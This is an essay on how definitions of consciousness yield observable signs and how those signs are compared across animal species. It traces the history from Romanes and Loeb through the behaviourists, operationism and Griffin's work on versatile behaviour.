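# Operational definitions of consciousness and the comparison of its signs across species

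## How a definition of consciousness yields observable signs

Research on animal consciousness tries to find out which animals have experiences and what those experiences are like. It draws on psychology, neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. The answers matter for animal welfare law and for medicine, where a rat that feels nothing would be a doubtful model for a patient in pain. Nobody can observe another creature's experience directly, so researchers look for observable signs, such as a kind of learning or a pattern of brain activity, and argue that these accompany experience. Which signs they look for depends on how they define consciousness, and the word has several meanings.

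### The senses of "consciousness"

A dog lying by a front door is conscious in the plainest sense if it is awake and responds to what happens around it. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* (LeDoux, 2025) calls this creature consciousness and attributes it to all animals. This standard is easy to meet. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) points out that a Venus flytrap and a phone camera are also sensitive to their surroundings, and that there is little reason to think either has experiences.

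A second sense concerns what an animal can do with information. The philosopher Ned Block coined the term access consciousness for it. In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, Block (1994) calls a mental state access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He gave speech the least weight because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have such states. If the dog hears someone pick up the lead and works out from this that a walk is coming, it has access consciousness of the sound. Experiments would have to show whether dogs do work things out in this way.

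Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. A creature has it if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that creature. This is what most researchers mean when they ask whether an animal is conscious. Few people doubt that dogs have it, though Cleeremans and colleagues concede that no direct test exists. Sentience, in its narrower use, is the part of phenomenal consciousness that feels good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Some writers use "sentience" for any experience, and LeDoux notes a weaker use that means only the ability to respond to stimuli. Self-awareness is a separate concept with several kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* lists awareness of one's own body, of one's own mental states, of how others see one, and of oneself as a character in a life story. Cleeremans and colleagues find no convincing evidence that dogs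 can reflect on themselves as the subject of their experiences.

The same behavior in a dog can show that it is certainly conscious, show that it is probably conscious, or leave the question unsettled, depending on the definition of consciousness.

Block compares the confusion to an episode in seventeenth-century physics. Experimenters in Florence used one phrase, roughly "degree of heat", for both temperature and heat. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time. A ranking of species can go wrong in the same way if one researcher measures reasoning, another measures pain, and both report on "consciousness". Some researchers think that many species are conscious in one sense but not another. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, argues that conscious access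 was widespread in evolution long before phenomenal consciousness appeared, and that most animal species have no feelings.

Although these senses of consciousness are distinct, one can still be evidence for another. Fever is evidence of influenza, even though either can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this analogy to defend the usual practice of treating what animals can do as evidence of phenomenal consciousness.

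### Description, example and operation

Defining consciousness as "something it is like" identifies the topic by description but gives an experimenter nothing to measure. *Consciousness and Energy Processing in Neural Systems* makes this criticism and contrasts the phrase with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to grade a patient's consciousness from responses to sound and touch.

Fuller descriptions of consciousness tend to be circular. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) note in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* that anyone who defines it directly uses words such as "experience", "feeling" and "perceiving", and then needs the same family of words to define those. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to it.

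Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* defines consciousness by example, as one might explain "furniture" by listing tables and chairs and then ruling out doors and sinks. His positive examples include seeing a page of text, having a headache, imagining a tune, feeling sudden fear on the road, and dreaming. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, knowing that six times four is twenty-four while not thinking about it, and an image that appears for a few milliseconds before another display masks it. Consciousness is the most obvious feature that the first group has and the second lacks. He prefers this to a definition by function because researchers disagree about what consciousness does, if anything, and a definition should not settle that in advance.

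The method assumes that the examples share one feature. Some philosophers doubt this. If pointing inward picks out a loose family of properties, and an animal has only some of them, there may be no fact about whether that animal is conscious. The method also leaves the hard cases open. Schwitzgebel intends this, because he wants a concept that lets people wonder whether a snail is conscious when someone touches its eyestalk, and then investigate. The snail would be conscious by definition if "conscious" meant "sensitive to stimuli", but not if it meant having processes that a sophisticated faculty of introspection can report.

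An operational definition names the observations that decide whether a word applies. In its strict form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, a concept means nothing more than the operations for measuring it. Passing a properly conducted test is then what "conscious" means, so the test cannot be wrong about consciousness. Pennartz and colleagues use "operational" more loosely, for signs concrete enough to apply when observing an animal. A test based on such signs can be wrong, so someone has to argue that it is a good one.

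### The chain from definition to comparison

Researchers usually start from a definition, pick out a feature of experience, propose a function for it, derive an observable sign of that function, test for the sign, and compare species. Pennartz and colleagues follow this order explicitly. One feature they pick out is "situatedness", a subject's experience of being inside a scene, with its body at some place in it. They propose that this gives the animal a survey of its surroundings and its body, drawn from several senses at once, which it can use for complex decisions. An animal that decides in this way should act for the sake of results and not only from habit, so they treat goal-directed behaviour as a sign. In the standard test, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, or breaks the link between pressing and getting it. A rat that was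 pressing to get the food presses less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing.

Each step from definition to sign adds an assumption. In defining consciousness, researchers assume that the word refers to one thing. In choosing a feature, they assume that what people notice in their own experience is true of experience in general. Pennartz and colleagues say only that their list describes healthy, full-blown experience, and Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, warns that researchers who start from humans can easily mistake a human peculiarity for a necessary feature.

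The step to a function is probably the weakest. It assumes that experience does something, and researchers have proposed functions as different as forming justified beliefs and managing a complicated body. Consciousness may also be a by-product. Mikhalevich considers the popular idea that consciousness makes information available throughout the brain. Spreading information this way is plainly useful, but this explains access consciousness, and it remains unclear whether the information is also felt, or whether the feeling contributes anything. Three decades earlier, Block had called the move from access consciousness to felt experience a fallacy, when others reasoned about the function of consciousness from brain-damaged patients who guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. Collecting more data does not easily solve the problem. Mikhalevich observes that researchers who knew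 the function would know which animals to test, but finding the function requires data from many species, and getting those data requires reliable signs.

Even when the function of consciousness is settled, a sign of it is only good if the animal could not produce that sign unconsciously. LeDoux gives the example of fear. People in danger often feel afraid, and a rat in danger freezes and its heart rate rises. LeDoux argues that the feeling of fear does not cause these responses, and that one set of circuits controls them while another constructs the feeling in parallel. If so, freezing would not show that the rat feels afraid, although it may well.

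The test then assumes that an animal's score reflects its abilities. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) reports that standard laboratory tasks, such as matching a picture to one shown earlier, have given strong evidence in mammals and birds but mixed or limited results in reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects. But these tasks take long training and may not suit what an animal naturally does or wants. A fish may fail one because it lacks the ability or only because the task doesn't suit it.

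Comparing signs of consciousness across species assumes that a sign means the same thing in each. In an essay that York University summarised, Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo defend a cautious version of this assumption. They argue that when an animal behaves as people do, and experience best explains the behaviour in people, the similarity could count as evidence that the animal has experience too. This inference is reasonable for a monkey but harder to apply to an octopus, whose brain is organised differently.

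Some studies define consciousness without referring to its function. In *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, Ehret and Romand (2022) used "awareness" for the felt perception of a stimulus and "consciousness" for the planning and self-monitoring that may follow. They took the timing of certain brain signals from published recordings of people who could report what they perceived. A wave that peaks 200 to 250 milliseconds after a stimulus was associated with awareness, and more widespread activity from about 250 to 300 milliseconds was associated with consciousness. They then looked for the same timing in recordings from several mammals and from one species each of bird, fish, cephalopod and insect. The mammals and the bird fitted the human pattern, but the results for the fish, cephalopod and insect were unclear. This approach avoids the dispute over what consciousness is for,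 but it relies more heavily on the assumption that a delay measured in a human cortex means the same in a bird's brain. The human evidence also has a limitation. In several experiments the earlier wave appeared although the person was unaware of the stimulus, so Ehret and Romand treat it as necessary but not sufficient for awareness.

### Markers, criteria and the question they answer

The comparison is meant to answer what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the distribution question: which animals besides humans are conscious, so far as anyone can know? The encyclopedia treats what an animal's experience is like as a separate question. Nagel assumed that bats have experiences but doubted that people could ever know what those experiences are like. The privacy of experience supports his doubt, but it makes the distribution question hopeless only if consciousness explains nothing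 that animals do apart from talking.

A sign can bear on the distribution question as a criterion or as a marker. If it is a criterion, having it is enough for an animal to count as conscious, or lacking it is enough for an animal to count as not conscious. A marker only makes consciousness more likely. People used shininess as a marker of gold long before they knew about atomic structure, even though many shiny things are not gold. Pennartz and colleagues prefer "indicator" for this weaker kind of sign because "criterion" suggests a hard threshold, and they look for agreement among six indicators.

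Researchers disagree about what follows when markers are missing. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding calls the two positions the symmetry view, on which an animal that lacks enough markers probably is not conscious, and the asymmetry view, on which we can conclude nothing from their absence. He illustrates the case for asymmetry with bottle openers. Someone who has studied only corkscrews will conclude that opening a bottle takes a screw, but another kind of opener pumps air under the cork. We can check whether an opener works by trying it on a bottle, but we have no such check for consciousness, so a theory built on humans may describe just one way of being conscious.

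If finding a marker raises the probability that an animal is conscious, failing to find it must lower that probability, but may do so only slightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a marker occurs in 30 per cent of conscious species and 3 per cent of the others. For an animal that starts at even odds, finding the marker multiplies the odds of consciousness by ten, which raises the probability to about 91 per cent. Failing to find it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, which lowers the probability to about 42 per cent. Nobody knows the true rates, because working them out would require a list of conscious species, which is what researchers are trying to draw up.

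### Four animals and three definitions

In a hypothetical study, a team records whether a snail, a beetle, a rat and a monkey each tend a wound, whether they reverse a learned choice when the rewards switch, and whether they decline a memory test they are likely to fail. The results below are invented.

| Animal | Responds to harm | Learns flexibly | Monitors its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
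| Snail | yes | no | no |
| Beetle | no | yes | no |
| Rat | yes | yes | no |
| Monkey | yes | yes | yes |
| Conscious species, if the column defines the word | snail, rat, monkey | beetle, rat, monkey | monkey |

If three researchers each adopt a different column of the table as their definition, they will publish three different lists, even though they accept all the same observations. The first two lists are equally long, but one includes the snail and the other the beetle, so the dispute is not simply about how strict to be. Testing more snails would not settle it, because the researchers already agree on what snails do.

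It is circular to define consciousness as flexible learning, observe that a beetle learns flexibly, and conclude that the beetle is conscious. The observation is evidence about learning, and only the definition connects it to consciousness. Definitions can also exclude animals in this way, which Mikhalevich calls "definitional fiat". Her examples are theories that tie consciousness to language or to structures of the mammalian cortex, which exclude many animals before anyone has examined them. She compares this to defining "flight" as the mechanics of a bird's body, which would mean that bats and bees do not fly.

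The same observation is more informative if the researcher defines "conscious" as having experiences and proposes flexible learning as a marker of it. That proposal can be tested and could prove false. For instance, an experiment could check whether people can reverse a learned choice about images they report not having seen. If they can, the beetle's success is weak evidence of experience. Otherwise it is somewhat better evidence, though it still depends on the assumption that beetles and people need experience for the same things.

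## Early criteria of mind and behaviourist definitions, 1882 to 1945

### Learning as the sign of mind

The idea that learning is a sign of consciousness goes back at least to 1882, when George Romanes, a British naturalist and protégé of Charles Darwin, made it his test for animals. He started from the fact that people know only their own minds directly and infer all others from behaviour. In *Animal Intelligence*, he gave two reasons why nobody infers a mind from the movement of a river. A river is too unlike a human body for the analogy to hold, and it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, whereas an animal seems to choose.

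Apparent choice was still too weak a sign of mind, because reflexes can look intentional. If a man's broken back cuts the nervous connection between his brain and his legs, his feet still pull away when tickled, though he is unaware of it. Romanes therefore tested for mind by whether an animal learns from its own experience to make new adjustments or modify old ones. Heredity cannot have prepared for changes to an individual animal's nervous system during its life, so an animal that learns is doing more than carrying out inherited reflexes.

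This argument shows that learned behaviour is not inherited, but not that the learner is conscious, because a nervous system might adjust itself without any feeling. Romanes came close to admitting this in *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883). He wrote that the nerves of the stomach adapt its movements to what has happened to it before, and that if the stomach were a separate creature, people might take it for a dimly intelligent one. He replied only that he knew of no mindless thing that could imitate learning to any great extent. He was more careful about failure to learn, which does not prove that an animal has no mind, because the animal may have a poor memory or too little mind to cope with something new. In present-day terms, Romanes treated learning as a marker of mind and took the asymmetry view of it.

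He also conceded that the evidence is weaker for animals that are less like people. He did not count this against his criterion, since any other criterion would rest on the same analogy.

In practice the test depended on knowing that an animal had learned something, and much of the evidence came from anecdotes. In *The Animal Mind*, the American psychologist Margaret Washburn (1908) collected some that had been misinterpreted. As a boy, the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt kept a spider in a box beside a fly trap, with a sliding door between them. One day the door would not close because the spider had run threads beneath it. Wundt supposed that the spider had learned to associate the closed door with hunger and had used its web to hold the door up. The spider researchers Mr and Mrs Peckham later pointed out that a confined spider walks repeatedly around its cage and leaves silk wherever it goes.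 The threads would therefore have been under the door whether or not the spider had learned anything.

### Loeb's definition and Bethe's crabs

Jacques Loeb, a physiologist at the University of Chicago, defined consciousness in terms of learning, which had previously been treated as a sign of it. Some of his colleagues considered an animal conscious whenever it acted as a sensible person would. In *Comparative Physiology of the Brain and Comparative Psychology*, Loeb (1900) replied that the same external conditions govern a moth flying into a flame and a plant turning towards light, although the plant has no nerves. If purposeful movement showed a mind, he argued, then plants, machines and ultimately atoms would have minds.

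Loeb proposed associative memory instead. An animal has it if a stimulus can produce, besides its own natural effects, the effects of other stimuli that once acted at nearly the same time. A dog that runs to the kitchen at the clink of its bowl has associative memory, because the sound now produces an effect that only food used to produce. Loeb reasoned that any animal that can be trained has associative memory, and that any animal with associative memory is conscious. The second claim followed from his definition of consciousness as "only a metaphysical term for phenomena which are determined by associative memory".

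By this criterion, Loeb judged that wasps had associative memory, while worms, jellyfish and their relatives, and the single-celled organisms then called Infusoria did not have "a trace" of it. He thought sharks and frogs had little or none, and that even in species that had it, the young acquired it only at a certain stage of growth. He did not find such an abrupt boundary strange, since a gas also turns suddenly into a liquid when one variable changes.

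Washburn noticed how much Loeb differed from Romanes. Romanes had drawn no conclusion from an animal's failure to learn, whereas Loeb wrote as though a lack of proof of consciousness were disproof. In practice, Loeb's approach lets an experimenter who fails to teach an animal something conclude that it has no consciousness.

In the 1890s the German physiologist Albrecht Bethe tested whether shore crabs could learn to avoid a dangerous object. They had not learned to do so after five exposures, or even a few more, and he concluded that crabs have no psychic processes. Similar experiments persuaded him that ants and bees are reflex machines. Using the same criterion of learning, Loeb attributed mind to wasps, while Bethe denied it to ants and bees, two of their closest relatives.

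Other experimenters soon found learning where Bethe had not. V. d. Heyde's *Über die Lernfähigkeit der Strandkrabbe* ("On the shore crab's ability to learn") describes a 1915 study by Benjamin Schwartz and S. R. Safir, who asked whether fiddler crabs could learn a simple maze, retain the habit for some time and then unlearn it. The crabs did learn. By Loeb's definition they were therefore conscious, although Bethe's method would have led to the opposite conclusion. The more natural reading is that Bethe had shown only that his animals did not learn within five trials.

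### Yerkes's six criteria

In *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic* (1905), Robert Yerkes of Harvard asked "Who is to fix the number of chances" an animal gets to show, by learning, that it has a mind, since one that learns nothing in five trials may learn in ten. He supposed that a crayfish might need a hundred or more experiences to acquire a response that a frog would learn in twenty, a dog in five and a person in one. An experimenter who stopped at fifty would find the frog conscious and the crayfish not, but more trials might change the result for the crayfish.

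Yerkes's other, more fundamental objection was that the ability to learn cannot separate conscious creatures from the rest if everything alive can learn. He thought that all living matter can be modified by what happens to it, and he knew of no organism that anyone had proved unable to profit from experience. His best evidence came from the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who had watched *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature. *Stentor* belongs to the Infusoria, which Loeb had judged not to meet the criterion. It can react to a stimulus in several ways, and one stimulus can change how it reacts to the next. Jennings described this as trial and error passing into intelligence, although the intelligence lasted only a short time. One could conclude that all living matter is conscious, but Yerkes observed that a criterion would then be unnecessary.

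Yerkes argued that a change with training does not show that an animal has learned by association, because associative learning is only one of several kinds of modification. This answered a reply Loeb might have made, that he meant associative memory specifically. Yerkes wanted researchers to find out how and how quickly an animal learns, not only whether it does.

He proposed six criteria instead of one, listed in what he considered roughly increasing order of importance, and applied them to the sea anemone.

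| Criterion | What Yerkes found in the sea anemone |
|---|---|
| Structure: general form of the body | Too unlike any animal known to be intelligent to count in favour |
| Structure: the nervous system | Too unlike that of undoubtedly conscious animals |
| Structure: specialised parts within the nervous system | Enough to suggest bare sentience and nothing more |
| Function: discrimination between stimuli | Present; it reacts differently to the kind and the strength of a stimulus, with signs of liking and disliking |
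| Function: modifiability, or learning | None observed, but nobody had made a careful study and he expected one to find it |
| Function: variability, or initiative | None observed, on little evidence |

Yerkes matched the three functional criteria to three grades of consciousness. Discrimination marks the lowest grade, which he called discriminative, learning by association marks the intelligent grade, and initiative marks the rational grade. He concluded that the anemone probably has discriminative consciousness and shows no sign of the other two.

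This was an improvement on Bethe. No one had observed the anemone learning anything, and Yerkes treated that as a gap in the research. He also gave behaviour more weight than structure, because researchers who rely on anatomy tend to deny consciousness to ants and bees, whose behaviour is intricate but whose bodies are very unlike ours. He thought it reasonable to believe that an ant's consciousness is comparable in complexity to a human's.

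Yerkes's scheme has its own problems. He named the grades of consciousness after the behaviour that he took as evidence for them. He credited an anemone that discriminates between stimuli with discriminative consciousness, but observers see only the discrimination. He inferred the consciousness by analogy with people, and the analogy was weakest for the anemone, as his own verdict on its structure shows. He gave no rule for combining his six criteria when they conflict, beyond asking for good judgement. He also held that every animal can learn in some way and that the mere ability to learn indicates a low grade of consciousness. Together, these claims imply that every animal is conscious, which is close to the assumption that he had said would make criteria pointless.

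Yerkes did not claim proof. He wrote that a naturalist asks whether an inference works as a guide to action, while a logician asks whether it must be true. He also pointed out that people's knowledge of one another's minds is no more certain. Between people, it is fairly clear what "works" means, because someone who misjudges another person's mind can hurt, mislead or offend them, but it is much harder to say what would go wrong for a naturalist who was mistaken about an anemone.

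### Washburn's unprovable absence

Washburn tested the proposed signs by looking for each of them in things that nobody believes to be conscious. Moving when struck is not enough, since a ball does that too. Animals put their own energy into the movement, but so does gunpowder when a match lights it. Animals also accept some stimuli and reject others, but chlorine is just as selective when it combines with the silver in a mixture of hydrochloric acid and silver nitrate. Irregular behaviour is no better as a sign, because people can be sluggish or irritable on some days for purely bodily reasons.

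She treated learning in the same way. When a simple animal changes its behaviour only after a hundred repetitions, the cause may be a gradual change in its tissues that does not involve consciousness. Lifeless materials also change with use. The wood of a violin responds differently to the strings after ten years of playing, and a steel rail that has carried trains for long enough may snap under a load it once bore. She gave an example from a living body too. An apprentice blacksmith learns what to do in a lesson or two, but his muscles become strong enough to do it properly only over the following year, and consciousness plays no part in that slow change.

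Washburn asked what kind of learning never happens unconsciously in people. She imagined a man locked in a room who eventually works out the combination of the lock, and who opens it at once the next time. His muscles have had no time to change, so he must remember, in some form, what he did. Washburn concluded that learning is good evidence of consciousness only when it is this fast. Her reasoning was better than that of Romanes or Loeb because she checked the sign against the human case before applying it to animals, but she relied on an imagined case and did not test whether people can learn quickly without awareness.

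Even then she doubted the result. A strong enough pain might change an animal's behaviour after one experience without the animal recalling anything. Cats and dogs also solved comparable puzzles so slowly that their speed gave no good evidence that they had ideas at all. Yet a cat's nervous system is enough like a human's that the cat probably has some consciousness. Speed of learning and similarity of structure therefore gave conflicting evidence, and both are matters of degree. She wrote, "We know not where consciousness begins in the animal world".

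From this she concluded that nobody can prove the absence of consciousness in even the simplest living things, and people still cite her for this claim. She did not say that an amoeba, a single cell with no nerves or sense organs, is conscious, and she thought it next to impossible to form a positive idea of what its experience would be like. She also granted that science has no time for "any one of a million wild possibilities". If learning had been a satisfactory test, the possibility that animals that fail it are conscious might have been one of those. Since it was not, she thought the possibility deserved consideration.

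Washburn followed a rule of caution from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who told researchers never to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later writers took this as a reason to avoid attributing consciousness to animals. Washburn understood it as advice to attribute simple experiences rather than complicated ones.

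### Watson drops the question

John B. Watson, who worked on animal behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, thought that the search for a criterion of consciousness had become futile, because the proposed criterion kept changing. A few years earlier it had been associative memory. Now, in some textbooks, it was the failure of reflex and instinct to protect the organism, which would mean that a perfectly adapted animal had no consciousness. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, admitted that such arguments had once influenced him. He now held that a researcher could assume consciousness to be present or absent anywhere in the animal kingdom "without affecting the problems of behavior by one jot or one tittle".

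He contrasted this with questions that make a difference to the research. Researchers have to test, rather than assume, whether a paramecium responds to light or whether a rat learns a problem faster with five practice sessions a day than with one. His own work on seabirds in the Tortugas, off Florida, addressed questions of this kind, and it did not require an opinion about whether the birds felt anything. To separate inherited behaviour from habit, he reared chicks and recorded when each response appeared, and he used nests, eggs and young as stimuli to control what the adults did.

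Watson's claim is a fair account of that research. He described every result in terms of stimuli and movements, and the results hold whatever the birds experienced. But he showed only that one set of questions can be answered without referring to consciousness. Someone deciding whether a rat needs a painkiller is asking what the rat feels, and that question remains even if students of behaviour don't need to answer it.

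The claim also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that experience does not affect behaviour. If it does, a complete account of behaviour may have to mention it. Watson's readers already knew a version of this dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley reported that a frog keeps many of its responses after a surgeon has cut its spinal cord or removed large parts of its brain, and he argued that consciousness is therefore superfluous to behaviour. William James replied in 1890 that pleasures and pains match the body's needs suspiciously well, since burning hurts, for example, but breathing does not. He argued that natural selection could have produced this match only if pleasure and pain have effects. James's argument does not establish which animals feel pain, but if it is sound, whether an animal is conscious could matter to the study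 of its behaviour.

### Consciousness redefined as behaviour

Some behaviourists were unwilling to give up the word "consciousness". Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, wanted a science of behaviour that could include everything sound in the older psychology. In *A New Formula for Behaviorism*, Tolman (1922) started from the premise that experience is private. If two people name and point to colours in the same way, nothing either of them says will reveal whether red feels the same to both. Only behaviour, or a readiness for it, ever "gets across" from one person to another. Likewise, when a mouse learns to respond differently to blue and yellow but cannot do so with red and green, the experimenter learns which colours it can use as cues, but not how they look to it.

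He then suggested that being conscious means performing, or tending to perform, several acts at once. A man is conscious of a chair as a chair if he is ready at the same time to sit on it, kneel on it, get up from it and so on.

Ten years later, Tolman defined consciousness differently. According to Francis Irwin's review of Tolman's 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he now defined it as a delayed reaction combined with a "running-back-and-forth" in which an animal samples its surroundings. Rats do something like this at junctions in mazes, where they stop and look one way and then the other before they choose. Tolman named this behaviour vicarious trial and error and thought the rats were working out the consequences of each choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that later recordings from rats' brains support the idea that they simulate alternative courses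 of action.

The observation has lasted better than the definition. Irwin complained that Tolman "saves consciousness for rats at the expense of clearness in the concept". Tolman could already explain what the rats did in other terms, such as their expectations about what led to what, and calling the rats conscious added no new predictions. A definition of this type could also cover more than its readers expected. Tolman defined purpose as persistence together with teachability, and Irwin reported that experiments could show purpose in a paramecium by that standard.

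Tolman's two definitions can classify the same animal differently. A cat crouched motionless between a dog and a food bowl, ready both to flee and to eat, would seem to meet the 1922 definition but not the 1932 one, which requires movement. No experiment could show which definition classified the cat correctly, because in Tolman's theory there was no further fact about the cat to test.

Karl Lashley, himself a behaviourist, had already objected to this approach in *The Behavioristic Interpretation of Consciousness* (1923). He distinguished behaviourists who leave conscious experience to others, those who admit that it exists but think science cannot treat it, and those who hold that mind is only behaviour. He put Watson's earlier writings in the second group and compared its members to the dog in the manger, because they could do nothing with the facts of consciousness and would not let anyone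 else try. He also criticised the arguments for the third view. One was that consciousness is not needed to explain what animals do. Lashley replied that Jupiter's gravity exists even though it is not needed to explain digestion.

Another argument redefined mind. The psychologist Bawden had called it a name for the control of the environment in the organism's interest. Lashley answered that such definitions "avoid the issue". People who believe in conscious experience say they are acquainted with something that no objective description captures. They may be wrong, but using the word "mind" for something else does not show that they are. Lashley thought the redefinition at best picks out the bodily processes that accompany experience.

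The objection also applies to Tolman. He could answer that private feelings can never be communicated, so science loses nothing by leaving them out. This point about communication helps explain why the distribution question is difficult, but it leaves open whether the rat at the junction feels anything.

In the second part of *The Behavioristic Interpretation of Consciousness*, Lashley tried to do better by starting from the features that introspection is supposed to find in experience, including its unity, its qualities and the sense of self. He imagined a machine that could perform every muscular and glandular activity of a human being. Red light sets off a pattern of reactions in the machine, which says that it sees red, and green light sets off another pattern. The machine cannot respond to the separate parts of either pattern, so the two seem different to it in a way that it cannot analyse.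 Lashley argued that this is all anyone can say about the quality of a colour. If someone brushes the machine's case while it is reading, a limb scratches the spot and the reading continues, but a pinprick makes it cry out and lose its place. Lashley concluded that such a machine would be fully conscious.

Lashley foresaw the objection that his account leaves out what red is like. He replied that he could find nothing in his own experience that words failed to capture, and that if there were such a thing, no science could study it. This is more candid than Bawden's redefinition, because Lashley took his opponents' description of experience as his standard. But his list contained only what people can put into words, so anyone who thinks a colour has a felt quality beyond description will say that he left out the disputed item from the start.

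His account is also hard to apply to animals, because he made the mechanisms of speech and gesture the core of consciousness. A machine that reports on red lights fits that account better than a crab does. But he saw no sharp break between a simple reflex and the most complex activity, and so no reason to expect a clear boundary between conscious and unconscious species. He said in a footnote that attempts to tie consciousness to associative memory, conflict between responses or the handling of new situations had met with "rather dismal failure". He doubted that people can find the boundary even in themselves, and compared asking when consciousness returns during a slow awakening to asking when the soul enters an unborn child.

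### Concepts as measuring operations

Bridgman's strict form of operational definition provided a general justification for redefining terms. His main example, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), was length. A builder measures a plank by laying a rod along it, while an astronomer finds a distance in space from angles and beams of light. These are different operations, so strictly speaking they define different concepts, which should have different names.

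The doctrine appealed to psychologists who were tired of arguing about the nature of mind. In 1935 S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, tried to define psychological concepts in Bridgman's way. He took discrimination as the basic operation, so that finding out about a person's sensations meant finding out which stimuli the person responds to differently. He admitted into science only public operations that others could repeat, and in 1939 he wrote that an operation for getting at private experience would be a contradiction in terms. Bridgman, the doctrine's founder, disagreed. He thought each scientist's operations are ultimately private, so he gave less support than Stevens did to excluding experience from science.

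Critics have raised several objections to operationism, and each applies to research on animals. One is that, under operationism, a test can never be wrong about the concept it defines. Bethe's five trials with a crab would define a different concept from ten trials. Yerkes had asked who should fix the number. A strict operationist would have to answer that any number will do, as long as the experimenter states it, and could not say what was wrong with stopping at five.

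If each test defined its own concept, nobody could improve a test. Researchers who replace a crude thermometer with a better one believe that both measure temperature and that the new one is more accurate. Under the doctrine, the new one would only measure something else. The doctrine also implies that a crab nobody has tested is neither conscious nor unconscious until someone performs the test, or at least says what would happen if they did, and that prediction already goes beyond what anyone has measured.

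Operational definitions cause the most trouble in comparisons between species. Suppose a crab fails Bethe's test and a rat passes Tolman's by running back and forth at a junction. If each test defines its own concept, the crab lacks one property and the rat has another, so the two results cannot be compared to show that rats are conscious and crabs are not.

Giving both animals the same test removes the confusion of names. If the crab and the rat run the same maze for the same number of trials, their scores come from the same operation. But the maze may suit one of them far better. A researcher who suspects this will want to make the test equally fair to both, by slowing the trials for the crab or by using water and a different reward. These adjustments are sensible, but they change the operation. They make sense only if the researcher assumes that both versions of the test measure the same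 ability, well or badly, and a strict operationist denies that any such ability exists beyond the tests.

Physical measurements can overlap. Over moderate distances, a surveyor can use either a rod or a telescope and get the same answer, and Bridgman accepted this as a practical reason to use one word for both measurements. A similar comparison for consciousness would have to use people, who can take a behavioural test and also report what they experienced. Washburn informally compared the two when she imagined a man at a combination lock. A strict operationist could not use such a comparison to justify the test, because it relies on reports of experience and treats the test as evidence of something beyond the test itself.

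By 1945, behaviourists were also criticising operationism. In a *Psychological Review* symposium that year, B. F. Skinner objected that Stevens and his allies had accepted the existence of a private world and merely excluded it from study. He asked how people learn to use a word such as "toothache" when nobody else can feel the tooth. His answer was that others teach a child the word using visible signs, such as a swollen jaw or a hand pressed to the cheek, and the child can then use it when there is nothing to see. An observer can also see an animal's swollen jaw, but the animal never learns to use the word.

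## Flexible behaviour, mirrors and reports without words, 1970 to 2001

### Griffin and versatile behaviour

For some thirty years after Skinner's paper, few scientists asked what animals experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, brain researchers were avoiding the same question about people. Donald Griffin, an American zoologist who had helped discover that bats navigate by echoes, did much to revive the question about animals with a book he published in 1976 and enlarged in 1981. Thomas Nagel had prompted him by asking, on a visit to Griffin's university, whether animals have mental experiences.

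Griffin (1981), in *The Question of Animal Awareness*, argued that scientists tend to underrate animals. Birds can steer by the sun and correct for its movement across the sky, but in the 1930s his elders had told him this was impossible because birds would need a set of tables. Bats can also hear echoes from flying insects, which authorities later assured him were too small to return an audible one. In a darkened room with enough noise to drown out the sound of wings, bats gained weight on fruit flies about as fast as they did in the quiet.

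Griffin suspected that the dismissal of animal awareness was another failure of imagination. But experiments had settled the earlier cases. The noise masked the insects' wingbeats but not the echoes, so bats that still caught insects showed that they were using the echoes. Nobody had an equally clean way to remove an animal's awareness without changing anything else.

Griffin's working definition in the book was that an animal is conscious if it has mental images that it is aware of and can use to guide its behaviour. An image could be a remembered sound or smell. Because this definition relies on awareness without defining it, an experimenter cannot use it to decide what to look for. Griffin replied that a chemist starts to analyse an unknown sample before anyone knows its formula. Late in life he defined consciousness as the subjective state of feeling or thinking about objects and events.

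Griffin came to rely on versatility as a sign of consciousness. *Scientific Approaches to Animal Consciousness* (Griffin, 2000) gave weight to how animals cope with novel and unpredictable challenges. Neither heredity nor training can have prepared an animal for a situation that is new to it and to its ancestors. An animal that copes anyway may be considering alternatives and choosing the one it expects to work, which is what people do consciously. One of Griffin's later examples was a captive New Caledonian crow that could reach a small bucket of food only with a hook. When experimenters gave her a straight piece of wire, she bent it into a hook in nine trials out of ten. She had used hooked wires before but had never seen anyone bend one.

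One objection is that a brain might produce new solutions without any experience, by recombining what it has already learned. Romanes's argument from learning to mind had the same gap. Griffin granted that complex and precise behaviour often occurs without awareness, perhaps in the great majority of cases. A learner driver thinks about the brake pedal, but an experienced driver brakes while thinking about the child in the road. Griffin inferred that an animal is most likely to be aware of what it is doing when it has just mastered something difficult, and less likely after it has done the same thing hundreds of times.

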